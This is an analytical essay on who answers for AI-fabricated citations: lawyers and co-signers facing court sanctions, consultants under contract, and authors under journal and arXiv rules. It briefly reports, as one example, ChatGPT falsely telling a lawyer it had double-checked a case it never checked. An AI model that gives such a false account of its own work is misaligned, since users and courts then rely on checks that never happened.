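In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit held that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", even when those tools come from trusted legal companies. Less than three weeks later, the Oregon Court of Appeals ruled in *Williams v. Honl* (2026) on a brief that attributed made-up quotations to real cases. The judges ordered the lawyers responsible to pay $8,044.25 in the opponent's fees. According to a notice from the Oregon Judicial Department, they also cited *Farris* in a footnote warning the state's lawyers about AI products from established companies.

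Howe has some defense. Lawyers routinely rely on a database service to flag decisions that a later court has overruled, and nobody expects them to read every later case instead. CoCounsel came from the same company as the database Howe would have used to check its output. A 2024 ABA opinion accepts that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

But the tools are not good enough yet. The Sixth Circuit cited the study of specialist legal products by Magesh and colleagues, and on that study's figures, a lawyer who files such a product's output unread will eventually mislead a court. This argument for holding the signer responsible would weaken if the products became as dependable as a careful junior colleague. A second reason would remain, because a court can question, fine or suspend a lawyer but not a program. Sharp compares relying on AI research to relying on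 a trainee's work, which a lawyer must also answer for.

One English tax tribunal suggested that people without lawyers could get safer answers from a chatbot by writing clear prompts and telling it not to answer if it was unsure. Sharp doubted that such instructions reduce the risk much, and said the critical safeguard is to check the output against an authoritative source.

#### Checking is cheap

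Checking that a case exists usually takes a few minutes. Forey could have searched the National Archives website for free. Manasco said that even a spot check would have exposed the fake citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*.

This check would not have helped Howe, because his cases were real. *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) describes a brief with the same fault. Renfer, the lawyer who wrote it, cited pages 295 and 296 of an appeals court decision that ends on page 295, for a statement that appears nowhere in the decision. For a lawyer, reading the decision is still little work compared with the harm. Howe could have searched each source for the quoted words in a minute or two, and read the two decisions in a fraction of the six hours he spent on the draft.

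Someone like Harber is in a different position. She didn't know that free databases of judgments existed until the tribunal told her. Even with the full text of a decision, a person with no legal training may not be able to tell whether it supports their point. A fair rule would require everyone to check that a case exists, but only lawyers to know what it decided. Courts don't state the rule that way, but the phrase "reasonable under the circumstances" allows it.

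Some people who represent themselves have legal training. Sharp recounts the appeal of a Mr Bandla, a solicitor whom a tribunal had struck off. Representing himself, he cited 25 cases that did not exist, never withdrew them, and argued that his points were sound anyway. The judge rejected his grounds of appeal and counted his former profession against him. In another English case, the judge nearly summoned two self-represented appellants for contempt over a fake case summary, but decided against it because a judge was unlikely to be sure, to the criminal standard of proof, that they had known it was fake.

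#### Failing to check is a breach

Some American courts hold lawyers to a stricter standard than Rule 11 requires. A California appeals court, which Bush quotes with approval, said that no brief should contain any citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. This is a better working rule than "reasonable inquiry" because nobody has to argue about what was reasonable.

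Courts should not treat every invented citation as proof of a breach, though. At least one trial judge has issued an order based on fake cases. A lawyer who found such a case in a real order and cited it would have made an inquiry, although it would have been unwise not to look further.

### What raises and lowers the penalty

At the bottom of the range, a court may impose no sanction. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a 2025 Oregon case, Green Building Initiative v. Peacock, in which a law firm had included two AI-generated fake citations in a brief. The firm promptly admitted this and took corrective steps on its own initiative, which satisfied the court.

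A federal judge in California imposed a slightly heavier penalty in 2026, ordering a lawyer to pay $1,001, take further training and circulate the ruling within his firm. According to Mealey's *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026), the judge held that a single instance warrants a penalty, although repeated conduct would be worse. California lawyers must report court penalties of $1,000 or more to the state bar, which probably explains the odd figure.

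The Sixth Circuit removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent the opinion to its chief judge to consider discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The court did not fine Howe or find that he had acted in bad faith. It thanked him for his candor and noted that this appeared to be his first such offense. The law firm Kegler Brown compared the decision with one the Seventh Circuit issued a few days earlier and found that courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on how harshly to enforce it.

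*Johnson v. Dunn* is the clearest example of that harshness. The Butler Snow lawyers admitted everything the working day after Manasco ordered them to explain, and she accepted that they were sincerely sorry. She still disqualified Reeves from the case, along with two colleagues whose names were on the motions and who had checked nothing. She required all three to give her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and she referred them to the licensing authorities. She imposed no fine, reasoning that if the fines of $500 to $5,000 imposed by earlier courts worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. She did not suspend the lawyers because a review of their other filings had reassured her.

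Artigliere, a retired judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, use that decision to question harsh penalties in *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025). They want courts to separate reckless misconduct from honest mistakes, and they point out that fabricated citations typically do little harm to the substance of a case. Manasco had already addressed part of this argument. When Butler Snow told her that real decisions supported the same legal points, she called that "a stroke of pure luck". She thought a lighter sanction for that reason would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip checking their citations. Her answer is convincing about the incentives, but it does less to explain why three lawyers who confessed at once should be removed from the case when the firm in Green Building lost nothing.

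#### Two briefs with almost the same number of fabrications

Oregon is especially useful for comparison because its Court of Appeals has set a fixed penalty for each type of fabrication. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, 2025), a lawyer had filed a brief with invented cases and an invented quotation. The court set the penalty at $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law, for a total of $2,000.

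Two later cases, both covered in Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), are nearly identical on that scale. In Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission, a brief had at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, so the formula gave at least $16,500. The court capped the penalty at $10,000. The lawyer had explained in detail what went wrong, introduced new office procedures, and responded to the court before the price list existed.

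The other case, Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, was a family fight over a winery in the federal court in Oregon. Three briefs for Joanne Couvrette's side cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight fabricated quotations that counted toward the sanction. The formula gave $7,500 for the cases and $8,000 for the quotations, a total of $15,500. The court left out three more quotations because they came from the nonexistent cases. Some reports give a larger number of fakes because they add cases and quotations together. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026), for example, gives "more than 20".

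Here the court went beyond the formula. Judge Mark Clarke dismissed the claims with prejudice, so Couvrette's side cannot bring them again, and awarded the defendants $94,704.38 in legal fees. The lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, owes the $15,500 and 85% of the fees. A local lawyer who had left the work to him owes the other 15%. Together they owe $110,204.38.

The sequence of events explains most of the difference. The first brief, in January 2025, cited two invented cases, and the second, in April, cited seven more. On the day of the second brief, the defendants pointed out the first two and suggested that an AI had hallucinated them. Brigandi's side filed a list of corrections that did not mention the invented cases. A week later it filed a third brief with six more invented cases. It then submitted amended versions that removed the fake authorities but kept the statements of law, without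 citing anything to support them. Clarke wrote that Brigandi had "attempted a coverup".

Couvrette differed in other ways too. The defendants asked for their fees, and Clarke worried that lawyers would treat a fixed price per fake case as a cost of doing business. Unrebutted evidence also indicated that Couvrette herself had probably used AI to draft the briefs. Rule 11 doesn't let a court fine a represented client for unfounded legal arguments, but Clarke counted her role toward the dismissal. He wrote that the silence of Couvrette and Brigandi "speaks volumes", the ABA Journal reported. Brigandi has since said that he never used AI and has pointed to his poor health. The plaintiffs have appealed.

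#### Repetition and false explanations

Courts treat repeated misconduct as more serious in nearly every decision. In *O'Shea v. Novak* (2025), a Florida judge dismissed a case after the plaintiffs' lawyer had used hallucinated authorities in eight related lawsuits. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit fined Irion and Egli $15,000 each, partly because they had spread their misconduct over three appeals, and ordered them to pay the city's legal fees and twice its costs. The judges also counted against them that they were appealing earlier penalties at the time, that courts had already disciplined both of them for a lack of candor, that they had defied the order to explain themselves, and that in doing so they had accused the court of harassment.

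Courts can punish a false explanation more severely than the fabrication itself. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), two California immigration lawyers had filed briefs with nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations. The ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that they blamed typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI was involved. They had not vetted citations from unlicensed brief writers, according to *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* (Varona, 2026). The court suspended both from practicing before it for six months and attributed the severity to their repeated failure of candor. In a Colorado case, the lawyer Zachariah Crabill blamed a legal intern before admitting that he had used ChatGPT. He received a suspension of a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

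Judges have good reason to give honesty so much weight, because they can observe it, whereas they can only infer what a lawyer was thinking when signing. A prompt admission also saves the opponent and the court from searching for fabrications, which is most of the measurable harm in these cases. When the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026, it said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

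Courts also weigh personal circumstances. California's bar court suspended the lawyer Ardestani for a year, with all but 30 days stayed, over one heavily fabricated filing. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that the court credited her for 14 years without discipline and for the strain of caring for her sick father, but held her lack of candor against her. Sharp took account of Forey's inexperience but gave almost no weight to her claim that she lacked access to legal databases.

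### Whether "everyone now knows" makes carelessness reckless

In 2023 a lawyer could plausibly say that nobody had told them a chatbot might make up a case. Bloomberg Government observes that judges have become more willing to impose higher penalties as that excuse has become less believable. Recklessness means going ahead with indifference to a known risk, so an unchecked AI citation may now be easier to call reckless, though not every one necessarily is.

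The word "known" is a problem because a person has to know both that language models invent cases and that the text in front of them came from one. Reeves knew both, but his two colleagues in *Johnson v. Dunn* did not know that he had used ChatGPT, so publicity about AI could not make them reckless. Manasco condemned them on the older ground that they had put their names to motions without checking anything in them.

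Howe knew that he was using AI but said he was unfamiliar with the product. The Sixth Circuit replied that the risks are well documented and that lawyers should not use technology without knowing how it can go wrong. That describes negligence, because it concerns what he *should* have known. Sharp distinguished more strictly between what a person should have known and what they knew. She wrote that the risks of AI research were well known, but still found that Hussain had honestly believed his client's citations were genuine. The English test for contempt requires actual knowledge, and general publicity can only be evidence of it.

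Publicity raises the standard of care, because a reasonable lawyer in 2026 checks things that one in early 2023 might not have thought to check. It also makes it easier to infer that a practicing litigator who pastes a chatbot's citations into a brief was reckless. That inference is weaker for a lawyer who trusted a product from an established legal publisher, and weaker still for someone like Harber.

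A specific warning removes most of these doubts. In April 2026 the Oregon Supreme Court noticed that the memoranda supporting a petition seemed to cite cases that do not exist. It ordered the petitioners to confirm every citation under penalty of perjury, as *Witkins v McGreevy* (2026) recounts. They admitted in their reply that several authorities were fabricated. But the reply, filed less than 12 hours after they received the order, cited at least four more cases that the court could not find in Oregon's reports, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026). The court dismissed the petition.

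## Supervisors, co-signers, firms and opponents

Courts have penalized lawyers who did not use the model that invented a case. A co-signer made the same promise to the court as the drafter, a supervisor had a duty to oversee the drafter's work, and a firm may have to answer for its employees. It is harder to say why a court should hold an invented case against the opponent, who did not write, sign or supervise any of the document.

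### Signing without checking

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide how responsible each of five lawyers was for two briefs they had all signed in a patent case. Sandeep Seth, who had practiced for over thirty years, wrote most of the faulty material while his mother and aunt were seriously ill. He twice asked ChatGPT for supporting case law, the second time by telling it to play a judge and write an order in his client's favor. The briefs contained one nonexistent case, several invented quotations and real decisions that did not support the claims.

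None of the other four knew that Seth had used AI. Robinson held that all five had broken Rule 11 anyway, because a signer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry, even to an experienced colleague. She fined them according to their part in the violation. Seth had to pay $5,000 and lost his permission to appear in her court. Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, and his colleague Kenneth Kula had read neither brief, and Kula was abroad on vacation when Lexos filed them. Each had to pay $3,000, and Robinson noted that neither accepted responsibility for signing.

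The fourth fine, $1,000, went to David Cooper, the local counsel. Many American courts let an out-of-state lawyer appear only alongside a locally licensed one, who also signs the filings. Cooper received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full, but checked no citations. He admitted the breach and voluntarily gave up sponsoring out-of-state lawyers for a year.

This arrangement failed on both sides of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a dispute over legal fees before Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted with AI and a local lawyer who signed. Aycock could not find four cases cited in the city's briefs and two cited in Withers's. Shauncey Ridgeway, local counsel for Withers, discussed the drafts with their author, Kathleen Wilson, but did not look at the citations. Mark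 McClinton, local counsel for the city, let his co-counsel Kathryn Williams sign his name to papers he had not read.

Aycock found that the two drafters had acted in bad faith and that the two local lawyers had only been careless. Williams had ignored her own firm's rule on verification and used a research tool she knew was not designed for Mississippi law. Wilson said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Williams had to pay $3,500 and Wilson $2,500, and neither may take a case in that court for two years. The local lawyers paid $1,000 each. Aycock also removed them from the case, which left both clients without a lawyer. She sent her order to the licensing authorities for all four lawyers.

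According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

Cooper was in nearly the same situation and was fined. Late delivery is a poor excuse in either case, since a local lawyer can ask for more time or refuse to sign. Accepting the blame is a better reason for leniency, but Robinson had already given Cooper credit for that when she set his fine below those of Joe and Kula. Her decision fits better with the purpose of having local counsel. She quoted another court's remark that their involvement gives a filing "a presumption of legitimacy", which is worth little if they don't check anything.

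Some local lawyers explicitly promise to be responsible for another lawyer's filings. Jeffrey Goldin swore to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania that he would remain responsible for those of Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer. In what appears to be the same case, Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports a fine for the lawyer who submitted eight fake citations. Her local counsel only had to help circulate the ruling.

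The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a ruling on a Mr. Rajan, a lawyer who had practiced for nearly 40 years and said he mostly did business work and left court filings to local counsel. The judge responded that any first-semester law student knows to check citations.

### Supervising and employing

A supervisor can be at fault without signing anything. The ABA's model rules require managers to take effective measures to make sure their firm's lawyers follow the rules. The ABA's 2024 guidance on AI adds that managers must set clear policies on its use. Supervisors must also make reasonable efforts to see that the people under them comply.

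Joe's firm, Buether Joe, had a policy banning AI altogether. The ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere, and Joe did not tell the court how the firm enforced it. Robinson ordered Joe to set up procedures for checking citations and file a description of them with the court.

The fifth signer in *Lexos*, Michael Doell, was a junior associate at Buether Joe. He had edited Seth's draft lightly, and nobody expected him to question the legal research of a lawyer with thirty years' experience. Robinson held that he too had broken Rule 11, but limited the sanction to a public reprimand because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position".

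The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) describes Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, a New York case in which the judge fined a junior lawyer and her supervisor $1,000 each. The junior lawyer had been a lawyer only since 2024, but she had used the AI and denied it. Her supervisor told the court that he did not know how to use AI, which the judge treated as a failure of competence. Their firm had to pay $8,000 toward the opponent's fees and expenses.

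The supervisors fared worse in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, an earlier decision by the Mississippi court that decided *Withers*. A newly admitted lawyer had drafted at least ten filings with hallucinated material, violating a policy her firm had adopted after the first problem came to light. The court disqualified her and two supervising lawyers from the case, ordered all three to send the ruling to every judge in their pending cases, and ordered the firm to audit itself.

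Courts disagree about whether a firm should pay when it had a sensible policy and one of its lawyers ignored it. In June 2026 a New York appeals court fined Michael Sanders $8,000 for a brief in a trip-and-fall case, and fined his employer, the Law Offices of Michael S. Lamonsoff, $2,500. Loudon (2026), in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*, reports that the brief cited nonexistent cases and attributed made-up quotations to New York's highest court. The firm's policy required lawyers to review AI output personally, and Sanders admitted violating it.

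The brief with misquoted cases that Brinsa describes led to the opposite result. The court spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but the lawyer had to pay $2,500 personally.

Both approaches are defensible. If a firm is responsible only for its own failings, training and a clear policy are a good defense. If it is responsible because it employs the lawyer and profits from the work, they may reduce the penalty but don't excuse the firm. The second approach seems better for penalties of this size, because a policy is easy to write and these cases suggest that having one proves little. Williams, who broke her firm's verification rule in *Withers*, was a partner there, and the lawyer in Brinsa's example chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. A firm that expects to pay whenever its policy fails has a reason to check whether people follow it.

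### Whether more signatures mean more checking

In *Lexos*, fake cases got past five lawyers because none of them checked. Kula understood that Seth was responsible for both briefs, Cooper relied on Seth and Doell, and Doell did not think it was his place to review Seth's research. The five names made the briefs look much better checked than they were, since five lawyers checking independently, each with an even chance of catching a fake case, would all miss it only about 3% of the time.

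Court decisions can't show how often this happens, because courts don't write decisions about fakes that a co-signer catches before filing. Cooper had found and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier *Lexos* filing. But the decisions do show how reliance fails. In *Lexos*, Seth's job was to finalize both briefs, and only he knew that the cases came from ChatGPT. The other four left the citations to him, and the team had no system for checking them.

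Fining people who sign without reading gives them a reason to read the document or not sign it. Robinson pointed out that Joe and Kula could have declined to sign. Two signatures from people who have each read the cited cases are worth more than five from people who trust each other. Cooper's firm is drafting a rule that would require its lawyers to check every citation themselves when they act as local counsel.

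Passing a draft through several AI models can create the same false confidence. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* reports that Amir Mostafavi, a California lawyer, used ChatGPT to improve an appeal brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to catch errors. Of the brief's 23 case quotations, 21 were fabricated.

### Whether opponents have to check

Mostafavi's brief led to the best-known ruling on the role of opponents, the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025). His client, Sylvia Noland, was appealing the dismissal of her employment claims against the owners of two properties in Los Angeles. The court rejected her appeal, called it frivolous and ordered Mostafavi to pay the court $10,000. It refused the owners' request for legal fees because the owners' lawyers had not alerted it to the fabrications and seemed to have learned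 of them only from the court's own order.

LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggests that this may have been the first decision to touch on a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations, and that it may hint at a new standard of competence. That is a lot to infer from a short passage. The court's second reason for refusing to award fees was that the owners had never submitted a sworn statement of the amount. It did award the owners their ordinary appeal costs.

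Later courts have been more direct. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes Nuvola v. Wright, in which a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations to nonexistent cases. The court said lawyers must do at least a basic check of the cases the other side cites. It did not penalize the lawyer, because he had cited no fake cases himself. In Billups, the Mississippi court said it expected all parties to flag the misuse of AI.

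The argument for a duty to check an opponent's citations starts from what lawyers already owe their clients. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these rulings, told the ABA Journal that representing a client zealously includes reading the cases the other side relies on, and a lawyer who does that will notice if one doesn't exist. Opponents are also good at catching fabricated cases because, unlike co-signers, they have no reason to trust the drafter. Avianca's lawyers exposed the fakes in *Mata* within two weeks.

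Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, sees a "slippery slope" in penalizing lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. The rules on truthful filings apply to people who sign a document or make a false statement, and an opponent has done neither. A duty to check would also add hours of work, and the client who pays for them has usually done nothing wrong. Refusing fees can even help the lawyer at fault, as in *Noland*, where Mostafavi kept the money that the owners did not get.

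Lawyers who report an opponent's false citations can face accusations themselves. A Delaware Court of Chancery opinion describes a lawyer whose brief contained nonexistent citations. He complained that his opponents had gone to the court without talking to him first, and accused them of using the errors to gain a "litigation advantage".

A fair rule would treat opposing lawyers who know a cited case is fake differently from those who fail to notice. A lawyer who finds a fake case and says nothing is letting the court rely on it, when a short letter would prevent that. A lawyer who never checked has served their own client poorly but hasn't misled anybody, so losing a claim for fees is a reasonable consequence, but a fine would go too far.

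Opponents who repeat a fake case themselves can lose the right to challenge it on appeal. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter to the lawyer for her former partner, Torres. Torres's lawyer did not notice and cited both in a proposed court order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeal court agreed that relying on fake cases was an error, but held that Torres could not complain about it because his own lawyer had submitted the order without verifying the citations. The result is harsh for Torres, who had not chosen the cases, but it rests on what his lawyer submitted, so it does not create a general duty to check the other side's work.

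Opponents who find a fabrication should report it where the judge will see it. Overstock's lawyers listed Seth's errors in a table attached to a reply brief. Nothing in the court's list of filings indicated an accusation of misconduct, so Robinson did not learn of it until she reviewed the motions several months later. She then acted on her own initiative, and Rule 11 does not let a judge who does so award the opponent's legal fees.

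### Reports that a client has paid for

Consultants make a promise to their client rather than to a court. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. A corrected version in October disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final installment of its fee, the Associated Press reported.

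Contracts for professional services normally include a promise, written or implied, to use reasonable care and skill. The firm itself makes this promise and is liable for breaking it, so the client's position is simpler than a judge's. The client does not have to prove dishonesty or find out which employee used the model. The parties can also agree on stricter terms, such as disclosure of AI use, a check of every reference before delivery, and a right to withhold payment if references are false.

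Contract law is less helpful in deciding how much a client can recover. Damages usually depend on what the client lost, and the department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. A consultant could therefore argue that the false footnotes cost the client almost nothing. But a client who commissions a review is also paying for evidence that others can check, and a report with invented sources provides less of it. Deloitte agreed to the refund, so no court had to decide how much less the report was worth. The welfare recipients whom the system could penalize were not parties to Deloitte's contract, so they could not have claimed anything under it.

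Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the false references before publication. Rudge had no responsibility for the report. He became suspicious when he saw a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university, because he had never heard of it and the title was outside her field.

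## Why journals hold people, not models, accountable as authors

Journals attach responsibility for a paper to authorship. Scientists don't certify anything to a court, and they have no contract with their readers like the one Deloitte had with the department that received its invented references. Instead, anyone who agrees to be an author agrees to answer for the paper. The main bodies that set rules for journals bar language models from authorship because a model can't answer for a paper.

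### What the rules require

The best-known definition of an author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow. Under its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, authors must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data, drafted the text or reviewed it critically, and approved the final version. They must also agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy. People who meet only some of these conditions belong in the acknowledgments.

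ICMJE does not allow chatbots to be listed as authors because they can't take responsibility for whether the work is accurate, honest and original, so it holds humans responsible for any submitted material that AI helped to produce. It says authors should review the output carefully and give full citations for whatever they quote. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January, and now expects reviewers and editors to disclose their use of AI too.

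The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals and publishers in all fields. Less than three months after ChatGPT's release, COPE (2023) also said that AI tools can't be authors, partly because they aren't legal entities and so can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. COPE holds authors fully responsible for their manuscript, including the parts that a tool produced.

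Publishers apply these principles in their own policies. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, addresses fabrication unusually directly in its policy *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*. It acknowledges that these tools can produce unpredicted results, such as nonexistent references, but still holds authors responsible for them. Its journals can also ask authors for their prompts and the model's output, which would help an editor work out where a false reference came from.

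### Why a model can't be an author

Kaebnick, Rasmussen and colleagues, a group of journal editors, describe accountability as the usual reason for keeping AI tools off the list of authors. The full argument has four steps:

1. An author must be accountable for the work.
2. Being accountable means being able to answer questions about the work, correct it, and bear the consequences if it is wrong.
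3. A language model can't do all of this.
4. So a language model can't be an author.

Step 1 has an obvious exception, because journals print papers by scientists who died before publication and can't answer for the work. A living co-author usually can, so perhaps a paper needs only one accountable author, and a model could be listed beside a human who answers for everything. But listing the model would then give readers no assurance about the paper, and would mislead anyone who took it for another person vouching for the work. A scientist who has died was at least able to answer for the work while taking part in it.

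Step 3 depends partly on what models can currently do. A model can explain a paragraph it has written, often quite well, and can draft a correction. But an explanation is only useful if it is true, and ChatGPT told Schwartz it had double-checked the Varghese case when it had checked nothing. Better models may fix that. It's harder to see how a model could bear consequences, since it has no career, money or license to lose. A country could remove COPE's legal objection by giving AI systems legal standing, but those systems would still need something to lose.

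Human authors sometimes fail to address a publisher's concerns too, and the publisher can then act without knowing whether a model was involved. In May 2026, the two editors and the deputy editor of the Journal of Further and Higher Education published an editorial there about academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references either did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026). The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three for more details and retracted the editorial on November 12 because their responses did not address its concerns, Retraction Watch reported. COPE's guidance supports this approach, advising retraction when there are "serious concerns about accountability for the research", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address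 paper mills, third parties, and more*.

### If nobody foresaw the error

ICMJE writes that chatbots cannot be responsible and "therefore" humans are. That doesn't follow, because it could be that nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, which arises when a machine causes harm, blaming the machine makes no sense, and no human foresaw or controlled what it did. For example, an author who asks a model to summarize the literature on a drug neither chooses nor expects an invented reference in the summary.

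Authors are accountable for what a model fabricates because they agree to be. People can take responsibility for things they can't foresee, as a builder does by guaranteeing a roof against leaks. No author can predict which references a model will invent, but the Royal Society warns authors in its policy that a model may invent some.

The gap is more real for blame. Suppose a model writes the code for a statistical analysis and makes a subtle error that every reasonable test misses. The authors still have to correct the paper, but they have done nothing wrong. Invented references are rarely this hard to catch, because a search for the title would usually expose them.

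### Less credit, but all the blame

Someone who uses a model to write most of a good paper may get little credit from readers, but takes all the blame if the paper contains an invented reference. This looks unfair, since it seems that the model's share of the work should count in both cases or in neither.

People earn credit for what they contribute and deserve blame for neglecting a duty. Someone who submits a paper without reading it has contributed very little and neglected a great deal, so it is consistent to give them no credit and all the blame. Checking the work properly would earn them more credit and reduce the blame.

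In *AI and Mathematical Research*, a position paper for mathematicians, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom point out that AI lets people put their names to a correct result without understanding it. They conclude that a published result is no longer enough to establish authorship or competence. Similarly, a person who only typed a prompt is still responsible for what they submitted, but may not have contributed enough to count as an author under ICMJE's conditions. In that case, nobody qualifies as the paper's author, and a journal that follows the conditions should reject it.

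The imbalance gives authors a reason to keep quiet about heavy use of AI, because those who admit it lose credit for the writing and remain just as exposed to blame.

### Co-authors who can't check everything

ICMJE expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for each part of a paper and to have confidence in the integrity of the others' contributions. They don't need to be able to judge every part themselves, so a statistician who joins a surgical study may be unable to judge the surgical parts. When something turns out to be wrong, all authors must make sure somebody investigates it.

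That rule makes sense for laboratory methods or raw data, which an outsider to the specialty often can't assess. It is less justified for references, because a statistician can look up a surgical paper's title as easily as a surgeon can. The simplest solution is for one author to open every cited source and for the others to know who did, an arrangement the five lawyers in *Lexos* didn't have.

### arXiv's one-year ban

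The preprint server arXiv applies a stricter standard. Dietterich (2026), who chairs its computer science section, reminded authors on X on May 14 that each of a paper's authors "takes full responsibility for all its contents", however those contents were generated. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a model's output, arXiv will ban them for a year. After the ban, it will accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them first.

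His examples of such evidence were hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to change a summary or a note that the numbers in a table are placeholders. Authors may still use AI. According to The Next Web, arXiv imposes the ban only after a moderator finds the evidence and a section chair confirms it, and the authors can appeal.

The penalty sounded milder by July, when Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can request reinstatement after a year. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv may first ask for peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

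Dietterich's justification was that unchecked output "means we can't trust anything in the paper", according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). This is convincing when a results table still contains an instruction to fill in the real numbers, because the leftover instruction shows that nobody read the table. One invented reference is much weaker evidence about the rest of a paper, and more than nine in ten of the affected papers in Topaz and colleagues' audit had only one or two invented references.

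An invented reference proves that nobody opened the source, which is most of what arXiv wants to punish. But the authors might have copied the reference from another paper without using a model, in which case they would have a reasonable case for a lighter penalty on appeal.

Some scholars told Times Higher Education that a one-year arXiv ban is too harsh for a first offense. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills and noted that authors can appeal. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv's staff could judge thousands of papers a year and the appeals that would follow. If they can't, authors who made the same mistake will be treated differently depending on whose paper a moderator checks. The ban will also hurt some people more than others. A professor can probably wait a year,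 but a doctoral student in machine learning, where new work circulates mainly through arXiv, may be looking for a job by then.

The sharpest dispute is over co-authors. Replying to Dietterich's thread, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether arXiv would also ban someone listed on a paper without their knowledge. Sigurðsson answered in CERN Courier that joint responsibility applies only to people who consented to being listed. Adding someone secretly is serious misconduct, and arXiv would generally report it to the institutions concerned. arXiv could prevent most of these disputes by asking every co-author to confirm by email, as others suggested in replies to Dietterich.

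Sigurðsson's answer doesn't help a co-author who consented, wrote one section carefully and trusted a colleague with the rest. They might well satisfy ICMJE and still face a ban from arXiv. Yet arXiv would not suspend everyone on a paper from a physics collaboration with thousands of members. It would let the collaboration identify and discipline the member who posted the paper without clearance, though arXiv might also suspend that person. There is a practical reason for the exception, but it's hard to see why a team of five that can show who was responsible for the references should be treated worse.

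### Disclosing AI use and checking the output

Authors have separate duties to disclose their use of AI and to check its output. ICMJE asks them to explain in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI. They should describe help with writing in the acknowledgments, and help with data, analysis or figures in the methods section. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. Disclosure helps an editor see where to look for problems, but the authors remain responsible for them.

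Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) is almost entirely about disclosure. Schnell was the college's provost, its chief academic officer, and in September 2026 its president asked a committee of five to examine how he had used AI in his writing. One work it examined was an article on chemical kinetics with Schnell as its only author. After peer reviewers asked for major revisions, he used Anthropic's model Claude to edit the manuscript substantially, fix computer code and generate figures. The journal required authors to disclose this kind of use, but he did not disclose it.

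Schnell said he had relied on older instructions to authors, from before 2025, without checking the new ones. He maintained that he did not have to disclose his use of language models, though doing so "would have been the best approach". The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. On October 6, Schnell wrote to the journal that he had used ChatGPT, but he did not mention Claude.

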